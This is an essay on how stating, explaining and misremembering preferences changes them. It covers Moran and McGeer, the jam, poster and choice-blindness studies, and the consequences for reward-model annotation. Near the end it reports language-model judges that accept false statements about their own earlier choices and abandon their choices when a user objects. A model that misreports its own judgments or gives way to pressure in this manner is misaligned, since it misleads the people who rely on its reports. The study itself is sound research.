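In ordinary life, much of the pressure to keep words and conduct consistent comes from other people. They rely on what Marta says about herself to know what to expect, so they hold her to it, and she learns to hold herself to it. If she tells her sister that she wants to take the job, her sister may start looking for someone else to drive their father to his appointments. If Marta then misses her visa appointment, her sister will ask what is going on. Marta can bring her words and conduct back into line by booking another appointment, explaining what happened, or admitting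 that she spoke too soon.

In a later paper, *Mind-making practices*, McGeer (2015) draws an analogy with chess. When an opponent makes a move that makes no sense under the rules, the other player assumes that one of them has made a mistake that should be corrected, and doesn't try to work out which private rules the opponent is following. Likewise, if Marta's conduct doesn't fit what she said she wanted, she can change what she does and needn't try to examine her mind more accurately. McGeer concludes that people keep their authority despite quite a few failures of this kind, as long as they remain disposed to correct them.

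On Moran's account, this influence is constitutive rather than causal, because the conclusion is the desire. This differs from Taylor's claim that an interpretation partly makes up the feeling it interprets, since Marta forms her desire by judging the job and need not have any view about her wish. She also need not say anything. If she makes up her mind in the shower, what she tells her friend an hour later is only a report. If she makes up her mind while she is speaking, saying it and deciding it are the same event.

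On McGeer's account, putting a preference into words both influences the preference and is part of it. Saying "I want to go" has ordinary effects, such as leading Marta to book the appointment and her sister to ask about it. But if wanting to go is a pattern of thought, speech and action, then sincerely saying so is also part of that pattern. Similarly, the opening move in a chess game is part of the game and influences the moves that follow. The causal part seems to matter more, because if Marta said she wanted to go and then neither did nor felt anything that fitted, hardly anyone would agree that she wanted to.

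If Marta makes Tuesday's statement true by what she does on Friday, it is unclear whether it was true on Tuesday. McGeer's emphasis on dispositions suggests an answer. Marta may already have been disposed on Tuesday to live up to what she said, in which case her conduct on Friday is partly a result of that disposition and partly evidence of it. If she had no such disposition and her sister later shamed her into going, it would be better to say that she came to want to go.

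Ghafouri and colleagues test whether a stated preference predicts what the person chooses. If people make choices to match the answers they gave, an answer can pass this test even though the person had no preference before the question. Comparing them with similar people who weren't asked would help here too.

McGeer and Moran disagree about what it means to need help. Moran writes that if he gives himself a desire through training, drugs or the cooperation of friends, he is passive toward it even though he produced it. McGeer calls him a "deliberative purist" and replies with the example of Farebrother, the vicar in George Eliot's *Middlemarch*, who loves Mary Garth but has resolved to help young Fred Vincy win her. When Fred goes back to gambling, Farebrother is tempted to let him ruin his chances. He tells Fred about the temptation, partly to hold himself to his resolution. McGeer finds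 this admirable and sees no loss of authority in it.

In a similar exchange with the philosopher Josep Corbí, Moran says he never meant to deny that people need such aids, and that a smoker may need more than a decision to quit. Using aids can even be part of deliberating. But a person who depends on them has to wait and see whether they work, and until then can't say with first-person authority what he wants. This position is less purist than McGeer suggests. Moran seems right that Farebrother couldn't simply assure Fred that his goodwill would last, though the resolution still seems to have been Farebrother's own, as McGeer says.

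### When desires and reasons part

People often go on wanting things they have decided not to want. A gambler thinks clearly about the disaster ahead of him, announces "I'm not going tonight", then goes anyway. Josep Prades, another of Moran's critics, adds that he could calmly eat a chocolate cake despite his own best reasons not to, without any obvious gap in his self-knowledge.

Moran agrees about the cake, up to a point. Someone eating it knows what he is doing and can say that it is delicious. But the gambler has lost a way of knowing about his future. Most people know where they will be tonight because they have decided, but when he says "I'm not going", others rightly don't believe him. Moran accepts that in such cases attribution can be the better predictor. The gambler's bank statements, for example, are a better guide to his evening than his stated decision. Moran also holds that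 people can take responsibility for a desire they reject by trying to manage it, as someone might with a phobia. He thus concedes the facts and limits his account to desires that respond to reasons.

Self-deception is harder to deal with, because a person who deceives himself may sincerely say he wants one thing while a different desire moves him. McGeer's example is Bulstrode, the evangelical banker in *Middlemarch*, who believes that God has chosen him as an instrument. His desires follow his reasoning without struggle, but only because his reasoning serves an unnoticed need to be important. McGeer concludes that a smooth fit between what people decide and what they want can be a sign that something is wrong.

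Moran had already allowed for cases of this general kind. In his view an avowal doesn't rest on psychological evidence but is still answerable to it, so sincerity doesn't make it true. He also points out that people can evade the truth as easily by making commitments as by observing themselves from a distance, as when someone with a long record of letting others down declares that all that is behind him. A sensible person therefore needs both points of view. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks avowals are infallible, but it is less useful for detecting self-deception in Bulstrode, whose deeds fit his words fairly well. The sign of it is that he condemns other people for things he permits himself, and he is unlikely to make that comparison.

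A third complaint is that Moran makes people sound far more deliberate than they are. The philosopher Jane Heal objects that "to a considerable extent we have our minds formed for us" by factors beyond our control. Moran agrees that most attitudes don't come from deliberation and that the capacity to settle them by reasoning is "partial, fragile, and imperfect". His view requires only that people sometimes reach a conclusion because of the reasons for it, which Heal presumably doesn't deny.

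Corbí's version of the complaint is that Moran leaves too little room for the passions. Moran answers that reasoning needn't be explicit, since a dancer who follows the music is also trying to get something right. He also distinguishes two ways of being passive. A person can take a pill and wait for it to work, or go along with a feeling for a while to see what sense there is in it. If Marta spent a week in the foreign city and noticed how it struck her, that would be part of making up her mind.

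These replies save the account by narrowing its claim. If deliberation only occasionally produces desires, a researcher can't use the account to work out how many survey answers are decisions and how many are reports. Neither Moran nor his critics try to estimate this.

### Two votes for the train

Suppose a conference organizer asks 200 participants whether they would rather travel by train or by plane. Ines, who dislikes airports and has preferred trains for twenty years, answers in two seconds. Owen has never thought about it. He thinks for a minute, realizes he could finish his slides on the train, and decides he would rather take it.

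Both of them tick "train", so their rows in the organizer's spreadsheet are the same apart from the names. Ines reported a taste, while Owen formed a preference and stated it. Neither lied or answered carelessly. Asking how sure they were might not reveal the difference, because Owen has just made up his mind and may have no doubts. Annotators' choices between AI outputs can hide the same difference.

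The difference hardly matters for this year's trip. Owen's answer may be as good a guide as Ines's, since he was thinking about this particular trip. If 120 people tick "train" and 95% of them follow through, the organizer needs 114 seats, whatever the mix of reporters and deciders.

But suppose the organizer then learns that the train has no tables or power sockets. Owen loses his reason for choosing it and will probably change his mind, while Ines will be annoyed but still take the train. The organizer can't tell from the spreadsheet how many people will do what Owen does.

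Next year's conference is in another city, and the organizer wants to reuse the answers. Suppose people with a lasting taste for trains, like Ines, choose the train again 90% of the time, while people who decided on the spot, like Owen, do so 50% of the time because they weigh the new journey afresh. The same 120 ticks are then consistent with 108 people wanting the train next year if all are like Ines, 60 if all are like Owen, and 84 if the group is evenly split.

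The organizer could learn more by asking about past trips. Ines's old tickets would nearly all be for trains, and Owen's would probably depend on what was cheap. Trips taken after the survey would be a less reliable guide, because Owen might enjoy the journey, tell a colleague that he is "more of a train person", and start booking trains partly because he has said so. In five years his recent tickets could look like hers, and only the ones from before the survey would show that he once had no preference.

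## Giving reasons for liking a poster

Suppose the conference organizer adds "Please say why" under the question about trains and planes. Ines has to explain a taste she has had for twenty years. She might write that trains are better for the climate, which is true and easy to say, even though she avoids planes because she dislikes airports. She would be wrong about her own reason, but the organizer would still book her the right seat. It would be worse if having to explain led some people to tick a different box.

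### Reasons that moved nobody

Psychologists documented the mistake first. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study, presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passersby judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewers asked whether position might have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

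In another of their studies, 81 students memorized pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", then did a word-association task that included naming a detergent. Studying the pairs doubled the frequency of related answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. The students could still recall nearly all the pairs, yet they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

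Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explaining a choice mostly infer a plausible cause, much as an outsider would, rather than observe the real one. Their explanation is right whenever the real cause is also a plausible one, so people can be right about their reasons without looking inward.

The stockings may be a slightly unfair test. A shopper who looks from left to right and keeps the latest pair unless an earlier one seemed better could truthfully say that her choice "seemed at least as good as the others". Position determined which pair she saw last, but she never treated it as a merit. Nisbett and Wilson also admit that they picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, but add that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports.

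More recent evidence is more favorable to introspection. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between homes to rent, or between movies, that differed on nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic for the homes. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best fitted the actual choices. The average correlation (1 would be a perfect match) was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of movies. Many people had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but leaving them out lowered the averages only slightly. Participants also did better than observers who had seen all their choices, so they were probably not just inferring their reasons from their own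 behavior.

These results count against any general claim that people don't know why they choose what they do. But Morris and colleagues gave their participants a list that contained the right answers. Someone asked why she likes a painting has to think of the reasons herself, and she may think only of the ones she has words for.

### Jams and courses

If people explain a liking by looking for a plausible cause, they may find a reason to dislike the thing instead. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, tested this by having 49 college students taste five brands of strawberry jam that trained experts had already rated. Half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, and the others wrote about why they had chosen their major. Then everyone rated the jams. The students' ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.55 among those who had written about their majors,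 but at only 0.11 among those who had explained their tastes.

In The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks give two reasons for caution. The students' ratings closely matched the reasons they had written, perhaps because they thought the experimenters would check. Most students had also tasted all five jams before explaining any, so they may have relied on whatever they could remember and name, such as chunkiness. In an early version of the study, five people explained each jam right after tasting it, and their ratings agreed better with the experts'. That sample is too small to establish much, but the result suggests that a fading memory of the taste was part of the problem.

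In their second experiment, Wilson and Schooler replaced jam with a decision that had consequences. They gave 243 students information about nine psychology courses, and the experts this time were students who had already taken the courses. One group just read the information, another wrote down reasons for and against taking the courses, and a third rated how much each piece of information attracted them or put them off. Both kinds of introspection led to choices that agreed less with expert opinion. Rating each piece of information seems to have had this effect by making the courses look more alike.

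Giving reasons had the weaker of the two effects. According to AcaWiki's *Thinking Too Much*, a summary of the paper, students who gave reasons did not rate the courses significantly differently from the control group, but fewer of them registered for the best-rated ones. This does not fit well with the theory that giving reasons changes a preference, which then guides the choice, because the ratings should have changed too.

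Another difficulty with both experiments is that it isn't obvious anything has gone wrong when, for example, a student prefers a jam that experts dislike.

### A poster to take home

Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, used the participants' own later satisfaction as the standard instead of the experts' judgments. Forty-three women at the University of Virginia came to the laboratory one at a time and saw five posters. Two showed paintings, by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous: a cartoon of animals in a hot-air balloon and two photographs of cats with captions.

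Half of the women, chosen at random, wrote why they liked or disliked each poster. The others wrote about their choice of major and university and their career plans. The experimenter told the first group that they would not have to hand in their reasons, and later dropped the sheets in a trash can. All the women then rated the posters from 1 to 9 and put the ratings in a covered box.

The experimenter then told each woman that the study was over and that, as a surprise, she could take home a copy of whichever poster she liked best. The experimenter left the room while the woman chose. The copies were rolled up with only the blank side showing, so the experimenter couldn't see the choice when she came back.

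| Poster | Mean rating, control | Mean rating, after giving reasons | Took it home, control | Took it home, after giving reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 6.62 | 5.50 | 33% | 23% |
| Monet | 7.48 | 6.59 | 62% | 41% |
| Balloon cartoon | 3.88 | 6.17 | 0% | 9% |
| Cat, "Gimme a Break" | 4.00 | 5.39 | 0% | 18% |
| Cat, "One Step at a Time" | 3.76 | 4.83 | 5% | 9% |

The Monet was the favorite in both groups. But 20 of the 21 women in the control group (95%) took one of the paintings, compared with 14 of the 22 who had given reasons (64%). At the control group's rate, about one of the women who gave reasons would have taken a humorous poster. Eight did, so the effect on choices comes to about seven people. With groups this small, the true difference could plausibly be between about 10 percentage points and more than 50.

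Another experimenter phoned the women at the end of the semester, an average of 25 days after most of them had taken part, and reached 40 of the 43. She asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and how much money they would want for it. To check the first answer, she had them read out the manufacturer's name from the bottom of the poster. The women who had given reasons were about half a standard deviation less satisfied, averaged over the five measures.

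When they chose, the students who gave reasons rated the posters they went on to take at least as highly as the control group did. They seem to have become less happy than the control group only after leaving the laboratory with their posters.

### What is easy to say

Wilson and colleagues explain the result by suggesting that people who look for reasons rely on the ones that are easiest to put into words. Someone may like a Monet at first sight, then try to say why and find that her clearest thoughts are that a haystack is a boring subject and some of the colors aren't very pleasing. She takes these thoughts to be her view of the painting and likes it less. Later, when she is no longer looking for reasons, she goes back to judging pictures as she always has, and if she took home a cat poster instead, she may regret it.

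The women's written reasons fit this account. They gave about twice as many reasons for liking each humorous poster as for disliking it (1.95 against 0.92), although the control group didn't much like those posters. For the paintings, which the control group loved, the numbers were closer (1.59 and 1.20). The attitude implied by a woman's reasons also correlated with her ratings, at 0.93 on average.

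That correlation could partly reflect a wish to be consistent, as Newell and Shanks suspect in the jam study. This explanation is less convincing here, because the women saw their reasons thrown in the trash and were alone when they chose a poster. They may still have wanted to seem consistent to themselves.

*Deliberation decreases the likelihood of expressing dominant responses* offers the simpler explanation that thinking makes people rely less on their first reaction. It notes that a poster's only use is to please the eye, so an immediate feeling is a good guide to it. On this account, which reasons the women gave matters less than that they stopped to think. But if thinking had merely weakened their reactions, we might expect the women who gave reasons to have rated the posters more alike, and the gap between each woman's highest and lowest ratings was about the same in both groups.

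The explanation of what happened at home is less certain. Nobody asked the women to rate all five posters again, so we can only infer that their old tastes returned. Anyone may also tire of a humorous poster on her wall, whether or not she explained why she liked it. The control group can't test this because only one woman in it took a humorous poster.

Among women who took a painting, those who gave reasons were less satisfied than those in the control group, with average scores of −0.11 and 0.27 after adjusting for how much they had liked the poster at first. The explanation doesn't predict this. If the trouble was that reasons led some women to take the wrong poster, those who gave reasons and still took a painting should have been as content as the control group. Perhaps giving reasons led some of them to take the wrong painting, but the numbers are too small to tell.

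Wilson and colleagues don't think reflection is generally harmful. They note that people can probably explain quite accurately why they like a can opener, since there are few plausible reasons and most of them are the real ones. Earlier studies had found that attending to a feeling without explaining it didn't disrupt attitudes in this way. In the poster experiment, women who had taken more art courses hardly changed their ratings after giving reasons, while those who had taken fewer changed theirs a lot, but the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

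Some kinds of reflection may even help. The review *Improving Patient Preference Elicitation by Applying Concepts From the Consumer Research Field* describes a study in which consumers wrote an email to a friend explaining how they decided which products to consider. Their explanations better predicted which products they would consider a week later if they had first practiced on 30 realistic products or worked through the best and worst levels of each feature. These consumers had made some decisions before describing how they decided, whereas the women with the posters had to explain their tastes before choosing anything.

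### A cause, at least

The poster experiment is better evidence than most that giving reasons changed more than the women's stated answers. A pure response effect would have changed their ratings but not which posters they took home. Their choices also suggest that the new preference was real while it lasted, though that may have been less than a month.

The experiment also partly avoids the problem of finding out what people wanted before anyone asked. Because the women were randomly assigned to give reasons or not, the control group shows roughly what those who gave reasons would otherwise have preferred. But this comparison works only for the group, so it can't identify the about seven women who took a different kind of poster because of what they had written.

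In Moran's terms, the women decided what they wanted by thinking about the posters, as Marta might by thinking about the job. Their reasons seem to have determined what they wanted that afternoon, but perhaps not what they enjoyed looking at in the following weeks, because liking a picture may be more like being thirsty than like wanting to change jobs.

So writing down reasons probably changed people's preferences. As with Marta's wish to stay, though, comparing two groups can't show whether the new understanding was also part of the new preference. The later dissatisfaction can't show this either. If a woman liked a picture of a cat because it was funny, her liking could fade when it stopped seeming funny, whether the thought "it's funny" had caused the liking or was part of it. The correlation of 0.93 doesn't settle the question, because an effect can correlate that strongly with its cause,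 and a whole with its most important part.

The women were also describing posters, and nobody recorded what they believed about their own desires. Taylor's claim is about people who come to understand a feeling or desire differently, so even a much larger version of this experiment would not test it directly.

### Merely asking

Asking people what they intend to do may be enough to change what they do, even if they give no reasons. Psychologists call this the question-behavior effect. In a typical study, researchers ask some people whether they intend to do something, such as exercise or give blood, and later compare how many of them did it with how many did in a group that wasn't asked.

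In *The impact of asking intention or self-prediction questions on subsequent behaviour*, Wood, Conner and Miles (2016) pooled 116 published tests and found that asking such questions had a small positive effect on behaviour, of 0.24 standard deviations. If half of the people would have exercised without being asked, an effect of that size would raise the share to roughly 60%.

Other estimates are lower. A pool of 94 tests gave an effect of 0.14, or about 56% in the same example. Effects were smaller in the more carefully controlled studies. For health-related behavior alone, 43 studies with 104,388 participants gave 0.06, which would raise the share to between 52% and 53%.

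Publication bias probably accounts for part of the larger figures. If researchers publish only the studies in which a question changed behavior, the published average will be too high. The health studies showed signs of this, and some of them had combined the questions with other attempts to change behavior. But the effect on health behavior remained above zero when the analysis kept only the studies with a low risk of bias. Spangenberg, Kareklas and colleagues emphasize in *A meta-analytic synthesis of the question-behavior effect* that the studies also differ a great deal in what they asked and which behavior they measured, so there may be no single effect to estimate. Asking probably has a small effect in most cases.

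Even a reliable effect on behavior wouldn't show that the question changed a desire. Asking people whether they will floss may only remind those who already wanted to. Wood and colleagues found little support for several explanations of the effect, including that the question makes an existing attitude easier to recall and that people act to avoid the discomfort of contradicting themselves. The explanation based on discomfort resembles McGeer's idea that people live up to what they say, but people who answer a questionnaire seldom have anyone to hold them to their answers, as a sister or a friend would.

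These small effects are fairly reassuring for anyone who measures preferences, because they suggest that researchers can often ask people what they intend without changing it much. Having to explain a preference seems to change it more, though the poster study is so small that it may exaggerate the difference.

### Annotators who must explain

Developers who collect comparisons for a reward model sometimes require annotators to justify each choice in writing. An annotator who has to explain why one reply is better must at least read both, and the developer can discard answers that make no sense. But the poster experiment suggests that the requirement may change which reply the annotator prefers.

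Asking for reasons could greatly change what a reward model learns. Suppose, for illustration, that the women had been annotators choosing between a painting and a humorous poster. In the control group, 20 chose the painting and 1 chose the humorous poster, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts to a reward gap of about 3.0 in favor of the painting. Among the women who gave reasons, the split was 14 to 8, which gives a gap of about 0.56. A developer who had only the second set of labels would conclude that people slightly prefer paintings, and couldn't tell from the data that the request for reasons had shrunk the gap.

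How much this matters should depend on what the annotators are judging. If one reply contains working code and the other doesn't, the reason for preferring it is easy to state and is probably the real one, as with the can opener. Warmth, tact and humor are harder to put into words, as with the Monet. An annotator might feel that the reply asking Marta whether she is afraid is kinder, but favor the other because "it answers the question more directly" is easier to defend. If many annotators did this, the chatbot would learn to be direct with people who need something else.

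However, an annotator's first reaction isn't always the better one to learn from. The evidence against explained preferences in the poster study was that the women who gave reasons were later less satisfied with their choices. Annotators, unlike those women, don't have to live with what they approve. A reply that flatters Marta might please them until they tried to say what was good about it. Wilson and colleagues similarly say it can be beneficial to alter some reactions, such as racial prejudice, by having people examine the reasons for them.

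The order probably matters too. The women explained their reasons before rating the posters. If annotators must submit a choice before giving reasons, the explanation can't affect that choice, though it may affect how they judge the next pair. The developer would also have some reason to doubt the explanation, since people sometimes justify a choice they never made when an experimenter secretly swaps the options.

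A developer could measure the effect by giving the same pairs of replies to two random groups of annotators and requiring reasons from only one. Using a single group twice would be less informative, because some annotators change their answers on a second viewing anyway. If the two groups agreed about code but disagreed about advice, that would support the explanation based on what is easy to say. It still wouldn't show which group's labels to train on. To find out, the developer would need a follow-up like the phone call about the posters, such as asking people who had received each kind of advice whether they were glad of it a month later.

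## Justifying a choice you did not make

People who explain a real choice may get the reason wrong, as the shoppers with the stockings did. Most people will even explain a choice they never made if someone switches the options smoothly enough.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the face they found more attractive. The experimenter then laid the photographs face down, slid one across the table and sometimes asked the person to explain the choice. Each person saw 15 pairs, and for three of those pairs the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face.

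People noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. The total was no more than 26% even including swaps that people said only afterwards they had suspected. People noticed slightly more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose, but not when the faces were less similar. Johansson and colleagues call this failure to notice choice blindness. When they described the trick as a hypothetical experiment to the people who had missed every swap, 84% said they would have noticed it.

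Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as the rest. One person who had chosen a blonde woman but received the photograph of a dark-haired one gave the dark hair as the reason. Another mentioned a smile while holding a picture of a solemn face, so people sometimes gave their original reason despite the swap.

### Coming to prefer the other face

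Defending a choice doesn't show that a person now wants what they are defending, so Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, repeated the card trick with 40 people and then had them choose from all the pairs again, with no tricks. People chose the same face again 93% of the time when there had been no swap and 57% of the time after a swap. When they hadn't noticed the swap, they chose the same face only 44% of the time, and so picked the face they had first rejected more than half the time.

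The 57% is better evidence than the 44%, though the 44% is the most striking figure. People may miss a swap mostly when they hardly care which face they get, and they would be most likely to change their minds about those pairs anyway. The 57% includes every swap, noticed or not, and the experimenters assigned the swaps at random, so weak preferences can't explain why that figure is so far below 93%.

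A swap also gives people a longer look at the face they rejected, and people often like things better once they are familiar. To check this, the researchers had another 20 people look at some of the rejected faces for ten seconds without any deception. These participants repeated their original choice 78% of the time, compared with 62% after swaps in a parallel group. The difference was barely statistically significant, but it suggests that familiarity wasn't the whole explanation.

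Believing that one made a choice seems to matter more than actually making it. Sharot and colleagues had people "choose" between holiday destinations that supposedly flashed on a screen too briefly to see, when the screen really showed nonsense symbols. People later gave higher ratings to the destinations they thought they had picked, but *I Choose, Therefore I Like* notes that this didn't happen when they believed a computer had chosen. Johansson and colleagues suggest that people work out what they like partly from what they seem to have done, much as they would work out another person's tastes.

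The second choices came in the same session as the first, so they don't show how long the new preference lasts. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) reports a computer version of the experiment with 32 people in Singapore, who rated every face afterwards. Twenty-five of them rated the faces again about 16 days later. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much higher these 25 rated the face they had originally chosen than the one they had rejected.

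| After the choice | Same day | About 16 days later |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Explained, no swap | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Explained after a swap | 0.38 | 0.55 |

The swaps narrowed the gap on the first day, but the effect was gone by the second rating. Explaining a genuine choice seems to have strengthened the preference, but that effect didn't last either.

### Morals and politics

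In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tested moral convictions, which people might be expected to know better than their taste in strangers' faces. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). As participants turned the page, a lightly glued slip came off the questionnaire, leaving their original ratings beside reversed versions of two statements. Someone who had agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale now appeared to agree that they should be permitted to.

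Participants corrected 47% of the reversals, usually by saying that they must have misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. But 69% of participants let at least one reversal stand. Even when the original rating was a 1 or a 9, they missed 31% of the reversals. Those who said they had strong moral opinions in general were no better at catching reversals than the others.

*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) tested whether such reversals last. In two experiments, with 140 and 232 people, participants rated policy statements on a tablet by marking a line from 0 to 100. The tablet then displayed four of their answers, two of which the software had moved to the other side of the midpoint. Half the participants only read out each answer and said what it meant, while the other half also gave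 reasons for it. Everyone rated the statements again on paper a few minutes later and about a week later.

People accepted about half of the altered answers. The table combines the two experiments and shows roughly how far their later ratings of those statements had moved toward the false answer.

| | Minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Only read the answer out | 20 points | 10 points |
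| Also explained it | 30 points | 20 points |

Ratings of the statements the software had not altered hardly changed on average. But the table leaves out people who corrected the false answer, who had generally been more confident of their original one. If we count every altered answer, corrected or not, the average shift was 12 or 13 points after a few minutes and between 5 and 7 after a week. These smaller figures are more reliable because the software chose at random which statements to alter.

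The extra effect of giving reasons is less certain than it appears in the table. People who had to explain their answers corrected about 55% of the altered ones, while those who only read them out corrected 45%, so the false answers the first group still accepted may have been about issues that mattered less to them. Across all the altered answers, the difference in how far the two groups shifted wasn't statistically significant in either experiment. People who spent longer defending a false answer also didn't shift further toward it.

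It is also unclear how much this would affect how people vote. During a Swedish election campaign, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, altered people's survey answers to place them in the opposing political camp. People noticed at most 22% of the changes, and their reported voting intentions shifted afterwards. But an Argentine study, *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, found no change in voting intentions. In the United States, false feedback made voters see themselves as more open to rival candidates, though *Depolarizing American voters* claims only that this happened "at least momentarily".

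### Fifty annotators

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, applied the method to AI annotation. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies from HH-RLHF, a public collection of human judgments that Anthropic released for training reward models. For half of the choices, a new page then showed one reply under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. On four of these pages, the reply was the one the person had rejected.

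The annotators objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 annotators objected to none. In one case, an annotator had preferred a reply explaining that people associated Lucifer with Venus, the bright "star" of the morning sky. After the swap, the page showed the other reply, which said that Lucifer is a planet, and the annotator praised it for "specific and accurate information".

That annotator had plainly accepted the substituted reply as their own choice, but most either hadn't or showed no sign of it. Wu had language models sort the justifications by which reply they described, and checked the results by hand. Only 42 of the 200 (21%) referred to something in the substituted reply. Another 69 (34.5%) described the reply the person had originally chosen, as when someone praised details about Columbus that weren't on the page. Another 71 (35.5%), such as "Good response. I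 like it", could have been about either.

Wu gives a 95% confidence interval of 86% to 94% for the share of swaps that people miss. The calculation treats all 200 swaps as independent, although each person supplied four and all 18 objections came from just 11 people. Treating people rather than swaps as independent would widen the interval by roughly a quarter to a half, but there would still be little doubt that annotators like these miss most swaps.

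The study gives no reason to think the annotators' original labels were wrong. They had already chosen when the experimenter made the swap, and an ordinary annotation site makes no swaps. Wu argues that an annotator who notices a swap and says nothing produces "the same corrupted training signal" as one who doesn't notice. That would be true if the site replaced the original choice with the false one, but otherwise the original choice is still on file.

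### Memory, trust and silence

Some annotators may have forgotten which reply they chose, since they had read the two unfamiliar texts only once and the page showed just one of them. Forgetting would be weak evidence about their preferences. Someone who can't remember which of two new wines she picked may well pick the same one if she tastes both again. Wu didn't show the annotators both replies again, so we don't know whether any of them had come to prefer the swapped one.

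They also had good reason to trust the page, because people misclick far more often than websites misreport what they clicked. Wu recruited only people with an approval rating of at least 95% on the platform, and workers who depend on such ratings may not want to tell a client that the site is broken.

Others may have noticed and kept quiet. Nine annotators who never objected during the task described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards, so 20 of the 50 had some awareness of them in total. In Singapore, 38% of people objected to at least one swap at the time. That rose to 75% once Taya and colleagues asked whether there had been any problems, and 81% later guessed that they had been in a group with swapped faces. Some may have been guessing or exaggerating, but it seems unlikely all of them were.

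Physical signs of surprise might show whether people who report nothing have noticed the swap, but so far the evidence conflicts. Johansson and colleagues report that people's pupils widened when they announced a swap and not when they missed one. Wu cites a more recent pupil study suggesting that some people who say nothing have noticed. In Argentina, people were less confident about altered answers even when they hadn't reported anything wrong. "Blindness" is therefore probably too strong for some of these cases. Still, silent detection doesn't easily explain why people later choose the face they rejected, since those who did report a swap mostly went back to their original choice.

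### What a false record does

Suppose Marta's friend tells her, "Last night you said you wanted to go," when Marta had said she wanted to stay. Marta was tired, so she believes her friend. She is now wrong about what she said, but she may want to stay as much as before. Accepting a false record of a choice therefore does not amount to a change of preference, or prove that the person had no preference to begin with.

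It can lead to a change, however. If Marta starts explaining why she would want to go, she may find some of her reasons convincing. In Moran's terms, she would then have moved from an attribution to an avowal. The second choices between faces and the later political ratings suggest that something like this happens. That would be causal influence, because people's preferences shift after they accept the false record, though often only partly and temporarily.

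Some of these results could be a response effect, because people who rate a policy for the second time may partly be trying to remember their first answer. Strandberg and colleagues note that ratings a few minutes later fell about halfway between the original answer and the false one, as we would expect if people gave equal weight to two conflicting memories. If that is all they did, their view of the policy itself may not have changed. A shift that lasts a week is harder to explain this way, though not impossible. None of these studies gave people an object to take home, such as a poster.

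Perhaps the people who accepted a swap never had a preference. Johansson and colleagues reply that people who got the face they chose picked it again 93% of the time. This only partly answers the objection, because those people had also explained their choice, and explaining it may have helped to create the preference. The moral questions provide more persuasive evidence. Some people missed a reversal of their answer even after giving an extreme rating of 1 or 9, and it is hard to believe that none of those ratings reflected a real attitude.

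The idea is more plausible for chatbot replies. Wu's annotators agreed with the existing labels on only 56% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. An annotator can disagree with someone else's label and still have a preference, but many of these pairs must have been close, and some annotators probably picked a reply only because they had to.

### AI judges

Developers also use language models to judge replies in place of people, so Wu tried a similar deception on fifteen models from eight companies. Each model compared 200 pairs of replies, stating its choice and reasons. If a model had chosen B, the next message read "Great, so you preferred Response A" and asked it to elaborate.

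Nine of the fifteen models accepted the false statement no more than 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. The original choice was still in the conversation, so weak memory can't explain any of these results. When Wu had the models first state only their choice, without reasons, four became significantly more likely to accept the false statement. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 52%. Six models rejected nearly all the false statements either way. Some models seem to have been comparing the false statement with their earlier reasons, and without those reasons they had only a single letter to compare it with.

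Open disagreement had a much larger effect. In another version, the experimenter described the model's choice correctly but said the other reply was much better and asked it to reconsider. Half of the thirteen models with usable results switched at least 91% of the time. So a model that can report its choice accurately may still give it up when someone objects. All fifteen models are older than the current leading ones, so newer models may behave differently.

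### Flipped labels

In a separate experiment, Wu tested how wrong labels in the training data would affect a reward model. Wu took about 160,000 HH-RLHF pairs and reversed the winner and loser in a randomly chosen 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of them. Wu then trained two kinds of reward model on each version, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion, and tested them on other pairs whose labels had not been reversed.

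Developers usually check a reward model's accuracy, which is how often it gives the higher score to the reply that people preferred. With 10% of the labels flipped, the smaller model's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, and with 30% flipped it fell by 4.5 points. But the average gap between the two replies' scores shrank much faster. For the smaller model, the gap halved when about 16% of labels were wrong, and for the larger one, when about 33% were.

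The Bradley–Terry formula shows how this can happen. In the earlier example, 730 of the thousand annotators preferred the reply telling Marta there is nothing wrong with wanting security. Flipping some of their labels at random gives the following result.

| Labels flipped | Recorded votes for reply A | Inferred reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 730 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 684 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 638 | 0.57 |
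| 30% | 592 | 0.37 |
| 50% | 500 | 0 |

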